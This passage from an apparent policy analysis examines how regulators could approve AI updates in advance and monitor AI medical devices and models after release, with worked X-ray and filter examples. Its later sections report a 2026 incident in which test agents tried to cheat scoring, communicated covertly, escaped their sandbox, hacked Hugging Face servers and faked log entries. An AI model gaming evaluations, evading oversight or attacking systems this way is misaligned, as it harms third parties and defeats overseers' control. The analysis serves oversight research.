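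Few developers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the researchers must have counted differently or made mistakes. The counts are hard to check because the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology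 devices.

Most of the radiology plans cover retraining, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the 43 plans in Dabek's study disclosed a list of changes and 83% a protocol, but only 72% disclosed all the elements the researchers looked for. The radiology summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None disclosed how the developer would monitor performance continuously, or how large a decline would trigger retraining. A hospital can therefore often find out which changes a developer may make, but not what would prompt them.

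Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, but many developers may have no significant changes in mind. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that fixed approval doesn't suit AI because models evolve with new data. But developers generally lock medical models before sale, as *AEGIS* points out, so these models change only when their developers decide to change them.

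### Two updates to the X-ray tool

Suppose the FDA cleared the collapsed-lung tool, which had found 92% of cases in its first test, along with a plan for retraining it on scans from new types of scanner. Under the plan, the company may release a retrained version if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity stays above 88% on a locked test set. The set contains 600 scans of collapsed lungs that the developers have never seen, half from the old scanners and half from the new ones. To pass, a version has to detect the collapsed lung in at least 544 of the scans.

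| | Spring update | Autumn update |
|---|---|---|
| Found on old scanners | 285 of 300 | 282 of 300 |
| Found on new scanners | 267 of 300 | 258 of 300 |
| Found in total | 552 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 90% |
| 95% confidence interval | 89.6% to 93.9% | 87.3% to 92.2% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The autumn update fails even though its measured sensitivity is above 88%, because 600 scans are too few to rule out a true sensitivity slightly below 88%. The company must keep the spring version in use or apply to the FDA in the ordinary way.

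The spring update passes because the plan lets good results on old scanners make up for poor ones on the new scanners that the update was meant to add. On the new scanners alone, the tool found 89% of cases, with a lower end of 85%, and would have failed. An FDA reviewer could have prevented this by requiring the tool to pass on each group of scanners. The company would then need more scans, because a tool that truly finds 92% of cases would fail a test with only 300 scans nearly half the time.

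The company could also reach 544 by making the tool flag more scans of every kind. If this raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%, radiologists would have twice as many false alarms to check, so the plan also needs a limit on false alarms. The FDA does ask developers how they will make sure that a gain in sensitivity doesn't make the tool too much worse in other ways, but a reviewer has to notice if the answer is inadequate. In an ordinary review, reviewers can correct a poor test after seeing the results, whereas a mistake in a PCCP applies to every update made under it.

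### Why a test set wears out

The autumn update fell four scans short of passing. If the developers learn which 60 scans it missed, they can add similar images to the training data until the next version finds enough of them to pass. That version may still be no better on other patients' scans.

A developer that learns only whether each version passed can still pass by chance. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the developer tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Versions of the same tool tend to miss the same scans, so the real chance would be lower. But if the 600 scans are unusually easy, they will be easy for every version, and repeating the test on them will not reveal the problem.

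The FDA asks developers who reuse test data to explain how they will avoid learning from it, but lets them choose the method. Under a stronger arrangement, an outside laboratory would hold the test scans, report only a pass or a fail, record every attempt and regularly replace some of the scans. New scans would also keep the test relevant as hospitals buy different machines. The laboratory would have to run the old version of the AI system on the new scans too, because scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable.

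*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan, to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to perform about as well as the previous version or better in each subgroup, the condition missing from the X-ray tool's plan.

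### Changes fixed in advance in Europe

The EU AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that lawmakers did not specify how much detail this requires. A developer might write only "retraining on new hospital data", and the notified body would have to decide whether to accept it.

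Most developers of Annex III systems won't need a notified body's approval, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could write its own plan for changes, approve it and later judge whether an update complied. Article 43(4) amounts to approval by a regulator only where someone other than the developer carries out the first assessment.

The rules on significant changes in medical device law don't match the AI Act's concept of substantial modification. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that many manufacturers freeze their models after sale to avoid the cost of a new assessment. The reform would bring predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into European device law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. Manufacturers of innovative products often can't anticipate them.

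The UK has worked on PCCPs mainly with other countries. In 2023 its medical regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for these plans. The regulators want developers to define planned changes clearly and to be able to verify them. The principles don't by themselves give a developer a way to get a plan approved in Britain.

### Trying the tool on a general-purpose model

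The FDA has begun to consider PCCPs for products built on language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper treats them as one of several options, from internal record-keeping to FDA authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics adds that a modified device might go through its pre-release tests again, with the first results as the baseline.

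These products still have a medical purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose that a plan could require developers to stay within. Even so, some changes to such a model are narrow enough to specify in advance.

| Change | What a plan could fix in advance | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New filter for dangerous requests | How many hidden test requests it must block, and how many harmless ones it may block | Attackers find wordings that the test lacks |
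| New system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation | Which passages may change, and which tests the model must pass again | One sentence can affect every conversation |
| Small amount of further training | Purpose, data, amount of training and tests | Safeguards weaken in areas unrelated to the purpose |
| New training run | Tests for dangers already known | The model gains abilities that nobody thought to test |

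The filter is the easiest case because, like the X-ray tool, it has one task. A plan might require it to block at least 99% of 2,000 hidden dangerous requests and no more than 1% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A new version that blocked 1,990 of the dangerous requests and 60 of the ordinary ones would pass. An assessor could check the result without knowing how the filter works, and could replace the test requests once attackers had changed their methods.

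Further training is harder to limit. A company might promise to use only 5,000 examples, all about tax law, but the number of examples is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. Casper and colleagues reported that a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety measures. The plan would therefore have to limit the results of training as well as the method, by requiring the company to repeat the safety tests after every round, including tests unrelated to tax.

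The plan fails when a new training run produces an ability that the plan doesn't test for, as the FDA's hypothetical intensive-care alarm illustrates. The developer retrained the model to recognise patients' instability better and found that it could also predict instability before it began. The plan had no test for prediction, so the developer had to make a new submission before advertising it, and could leave the claim off the label until then. A company can't withhold a chatbot's new abilities by not advertising them. If a new model is much better at finding security flaws, anyone who asks may benefit, whether or not the company has mentioned or noticed the improvement.

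A product can also change without any action by its developer, when the supplier updates the underlying model. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device companies can detect such updates and respond to them, for example through contracts and technical controls. A contract could fix the version, but the device company would still have to change when the supplier retired that version. Lenz points out that the quality rules require new verification when a developer changes the design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Such drift would not trigger the plan.

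A language model's test answers are also harder to mark. Experts can decide once which of 600 scans show a collapsed lung, but a language model writes new answers every time, so developers increasingly use another model to judge them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the PCCP guidance sets no standard for validating such judges. It proposes that a developer who uses one to select an update should also document an independent clinical evaluation under the plan. Otherwise the developer could train a model to satisfy its judge and then use the same judge to confirm the improvement, much as the X-ray company could tune its tool to a familiar test set.

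### Findings that expire

A PCCP lists changes after which the authorisation remains valid. Brundage and colleagues instead want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them is no longer met. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

A finding about a chatbot might hold only while the company runs the audited weights, keeps a particular filter switched on and gives the model no new tools. If the company connected the model to customers' email accounts, the finding would expire and the company would have to ask for a new review, even if nobody had shown that the connection was dangerous.

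Configuration drift is more difficult because it consists of many small changes to prompts, filters and other settings. Suppose an audited chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the company lets each weekly version refuse up to half a percentage point fewer than the one before. After ten weeks, the chatbot might refuse only 94%, letting through six times as many dangerous requests, without any version exceeding the allowance. The FDA's guidance offers a good remedy: compare each update with the original version as well as the latest one. With the same half-point allowance, the refusal rate could then fall no lower than 98.5%.

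Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, and review major releases and serious incidents when they happen. Automated monitoring would track the settings and the model's behaviour continuously. This suits AI companies better than a fixed five-year certificate. But an expiry rule works only if somebody has identified the right conditions. If the auditor did not mention the email connection, the finding would still appear valid.

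A certificate for a general-purpose model could combine the two approaches by listing both the changes the company may make after passing set tests and the changes that end the certificate immediately. The rule for changes on neither list would matter most. The FDA requires a new submission for significant unlisted changes, and a similar rule for AI would put the burden on the company that wants to make the change.

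### Are capability thresholds a kind of plan?

In their safety frameworks, leading AI companies already describe dangerous levels of ability, for instance in biology or hacking, and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. They then test new models against these thresholds. As in a PCCP, the company is supposed to decide on the tests and their consequences before it knows the results.

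PCCPs and capability frameworks differ most in what they permit. A developer with a PCCP may make the significant changes it lists and must apply for any others. A capability framework generally lets a company release any model that stays below its thresholds, including one with a dangerous ability that the framework omits. It therefore protects least against the unforeseen abilities that make training runs hard to approve in advance.

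A device developer generally needs the FDA's authorisation to alter its predetermined change control plan (PCCP), whereas an AI company can revise its own framework. California requires large developers to publish and justify such revisions, but not to get them approved.

Thresholds also leave more room for judgement. Two inspectors checking the X-ray tool's autumn update would both count 540 scans out of 600, but METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator could make thresholds more like a PCCP by approving them in advance and having an outside assessor run the tests. It would still have to require a broad new assessment after each major training run, because the approved tests cannot detect what they were not designed to measure.

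### Evidence that would settle the point

The FDA could have a laboratory retest a random sample of medical device updates made under PCCPs, using scans or records that the developers had never seen. If all 60 updates in a sample met their targets, the share of PCCP updates that miss their targets would probably be below 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. With so few plans in use, collecting 60 updates could take some time. The agency could also send the laboratory some updates that went through ordinary review. If those failed as often as the PCCP updates, the extra review would be adding little.

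A company that makes general-purpose models could let researchers test advance approval on its past changes. An assessor would write a plan using only what was known about a model a year ago. The researchers would then record which of the company's later changes the plan would have allowed, and give each resulting version a full assessment. The main result would be the number of allowed changes that introduced a serious fault the plan's tests missed.

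The researchers should report results for filters, prompts, further training and new training runs separately. If the plans worked for filters and prompts, regulators could approve those changes in advance and assign their limited staff to the rest. If new training runs regularly passed the old tests but were later found to have dangerous abilities, no regulator should let a company release one based on an earlier certificate. The assessor would have to write the plan without knowing what happened later, which is difficult when the company's past mistakes are public. Several companies should therefore take part and supply changes that outsiders haven't heard of.

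## Whether surveillance after release catches what assessment missed

A regulator that approves a product, or its future updates, on a limited set of tests relies on someone later noticing any faults the tests missed. Post-market surveillance can find faults that no assessor would, because customers use a product far more often than any laboratory does and in ways that nobody planned. But it finds them late, when the product may already have hurt people. How much an assessor can leave to this stage depends on whether people notice and report faults, and whether the developer can still fix them.

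### How device makers report harm

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a public, searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

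Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one if serious harm is likely. For software, a recall often means an update or a warning to customers rather than removal of the product.

European manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days if someone died and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. For devices in Class IIa and above, they write periodic safety update reports, which the notified body can read but the public normally can't. If a manufacturer has to correct or withdraw a product already in use, it sends customers a field safety notice.

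These notices are scattered across national websites. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* reports that researchers had to adapt their search to each regulator's database and screen many records by hand, because the naming systems had no code for AI. The EU had not yet launched the incident-reporting part of its central database.

### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

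Manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI medical devices by November 2024, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). Some devices were recalled more than once, so there were 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which led to 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

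The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation. Devices whose summaries reported none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The numbers came from FDA databases, but a spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm them.

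A later study found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, half of them within 15 months of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

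These raw figures look much like the earlier result. But manufacturers recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware and only 2% of the stand-alone programs, so part of the difference may come from the kind of product. After adjustment, devices with no information on a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be slightly lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of higher risk because they had set a lenient threshold of at least an 80% probability that the rate was higher.

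Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch quickly. But the companies may also sell more units, giving customers more chances to notice a fault, and they may have larger complaints departments. The two studies are a fair argument for more clinical testing before sale, but they don't show how many recalls it would prevent. They also don't show that the roughly 95% of devices without a recall work well, because a manufacturer can't recall a product for a fault that nobody has found.

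### What the reports leave out

Reports in MAUDE mostly fail to fill this gap for AI devices, although they should. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so we can't conclude from these counts that the two products are the worst.

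None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The missing location matters more for AI than for a hip implant because a model's accuracy can change with the hospital and the patients.

The categories are unreliable as well. Both deaths in the set were among users of the glucose monitor, but the text of one report described the death as unrelated to the device, and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later developed severe chest pain. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software, but the database lists it as an injury. A remote monitoring system would rank among the safest products by number of reports because it had only two, but both described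 emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a separate analysis in which 16% of 266 reports on devices with machine learning described actual harm to someone. This percentage doesn't show how often the devices harm patients, because MAUDE doesn't record how often they are used. Ten reports would be alarming for a program used on 5,000 scans but reassuring for one used on five million. European manufacturers must include sales volumes and, where practicable, frequency of use in their periodic safety reports, but these are kept in the confidential file.

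Reports are not even a dependable warning of recalls. Ren and colleagues found no matching MAUDE report or European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they probably missed some matches.

### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose the collapsed-lung tool fails to flag a scan late one evening. The scan stays in the ordinary queue, a radiologist finds the collapsed lung four hours later, and the patient recovers. The radiologist attributes the delay to a busy night rather than a malfunction. Even someone who blamed the tool might not report the miss, because the company never promised that the tool would catch every case.

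Babic and colleagues give a statistical version of this problem. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the program has not necessarily made an error, since it also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong. This error can be detected only by looking at many patients together, and the US reporting system collects events one patient at a time.

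Slow drift is even harder to detect. In one hospital, 200 of 10,000 scans a year show a collapsed lung, and a tool with a sensitivity of 92% misses 16 of them. If the hospital buys new scanners and the sensitivity falls to 82%, the tool misses 36. The extra misses come less than once every two weeks, spread over many radiologists, and none looks unusual on its own.

The hospital could still find the decline by comparing the tool's flags with the radiologists' final reports. If the tool flagged 164 of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 87%, clearly below the old figure. Researchers found the weakness of Epic's sepsis model this way, using hospital records rather than adverse-event reports. The comparison doesn't require access to the code, but somebody has to pay for it, and it leaves out collapsed lungs that the radiologists also missed.

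Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a product's training data or conditions of use, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. They accept that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Requiring manufacturers to measure performance at a sample of hospitals would therefore catch more than requiring them to report what they happen to learn.

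### Reporting duties for AI models

AI laws have borrowed the deadlines of device law.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
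| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

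Makers of AI medical devices will keep reporting under device law and will use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights.

These deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it overlooks. The definitions are also narrow. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident in California. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A chatbot that recommended a fatal dose of a medicine to one person would probably not fit any of them.

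The public can't yet tell what companies have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of the reports. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests. It requires an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, which will leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

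California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and was working with the attorney general, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026). It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

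### A break-in before any release

The incident behind the lawsuit shows that surveillance after release can begin too late. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model meant only for internal use did most of the damage. METR reconstructed what happened between July 7 and 13.

Many of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed that the scoring program would also check their methods. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring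 worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff had received several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
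- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the software store and shut it down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed.

By July 8, the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19 and that its staff connected this with Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face therefore understood the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had had the data for weeks.

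Probably none of the reporting rules covered this. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, which may exclude a research model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law did not apply either, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That may be too simple, since deceiving the developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The statute exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and whether it did is debatable.

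Medical device law's rules for clinical trials are a better precedent for AI than its rules for products on sale. A company that tries an experimental device on patients must report unexpected serious harm during the trial, before it has applied for approval. A similar duty for AI would cover training and internal testing. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked California lawmakers to monitor models at those stages too.

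### What a model's developer can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can know much more about how it is used than a device maker knows about its devices. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 100,000. A test of 30,000 answers before release has only a 26% chance of including a dangerous one. If the service then answers ten million medical questions a day, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, the company receives a complaint about once every ten days.

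After the first complaint, the company can search its logs for similar conversations, count them and divide by the total number of questions to get the rate that MAUDE can't supply. It can then change the model for every customer within hours, whereas device makers have to reach each hospital. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the researchers stopped counting, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

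But logs record what the chatbot answered, not what the person did next, so a patient who follows bad advice and ends up in hospital looks the same in the logs as one who ignores it. Some business customers don't allow the company to keep their conversations. Other users would reasonably object if staff read what they had told a chatbot about their health.

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how hard logs can be to read. Over 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained entries that agents had faked, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The investigators found no agent that had altered its records afterwards, but could not rule it out. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to discover. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack,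 and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

People who misuse a model don't file complaints, but a company that hosts the model can look for them in its logs. Once the company has published the weights, it has no logs of how others use their copies and can't recall them, so any harmful capability an assessor missed stays available.

Surveillance works best when a fault causes many small harms before it causes a large one. A few dangerous answers about drug doses may lead to a correction that protects thousands of later users. But a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus could do most of its harm the first time. In that case, monitoring has to catch the attempt before it succeeds, and a report due 15 days later is useful mainly to investigators.

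### How much depends on publication

A regulator can receive reports, order a recall or fine a company without the public's involvement. Confidentiality may bring in more reports, since a company that expects headlines and lawsuits has a reason to classify an incident as minor. Publishing some details would also help attackers exploit a flaw before the victims had fixed it.

METR's investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Publishing a report can therefore make it more cautious as well as more useful.

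But other people need to learn of an incident too. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* argues that when the details stay secret, other health systems lose the chance to learn from them and act early. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 may also have helped OpenAI's staff recognise what their agents had done.

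Publication also lets outsiders check the surveillance itself. Babic and colleagues could show that MAUDE lacks basic facts about AI devices only because the FDA publishes it. Nobody outside the government will be able to do the same for California's incident reports. A hospital can't learn from an anonymised yearly total which model failed, and a low total could reflect either few incidents or little reporting. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED points out that no equivalent law requires AI companies to tell the public when a model escapes its test environment. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but lawmakers elsewhere need access to that evidence to use it.

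Aviation offers a compromise. Pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes the accounts. For AI, a public entry could list the model, the kind of harm, the number of affected conversations out of the total, and the correction, while the regulator kept the logs and any details of an attack. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because so few companies make the largest models.

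### Measuring what surveillance misses

Hospitals could measure how much of the harm from AI devices is reported to regulators. Over a year, several hospitals could compare an AI tool's results with the final diagnoses, and doctors could decide which errors had seriously delayed treatment. Researchers would then look for those cases in the manufacturer's complaint files and in MAUDE. If only one in fifty appeared, an assessor could learn almost nothing about safety from a short list of public reports.

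For hosted models, a regulator could hire testers to pose as attackers without warning the company's monitoring staff. The testers would attempt misuse that looks dangerous but is harmless, and record how many attempts the company noticed and how quickly. They would have to vary their methods, or the company would soon learn to recognise the tests.

The 80 or more loss-of-control incidents that California alleges would be the most useful evidence. An independent team could establish who noticed each incident first, how long that took, and whether any test before the training run would have predicted it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff and see complete transcripts. For deeper investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether they caused the behaviour. Regulators could leave more to surveillance if OpenAI's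 monitoring caught nearly all of the incidents within hours. But if the victims usually noticed first, as Hugging Face did, assessors would have to examine a company's test environment before it switches off the safeguards.
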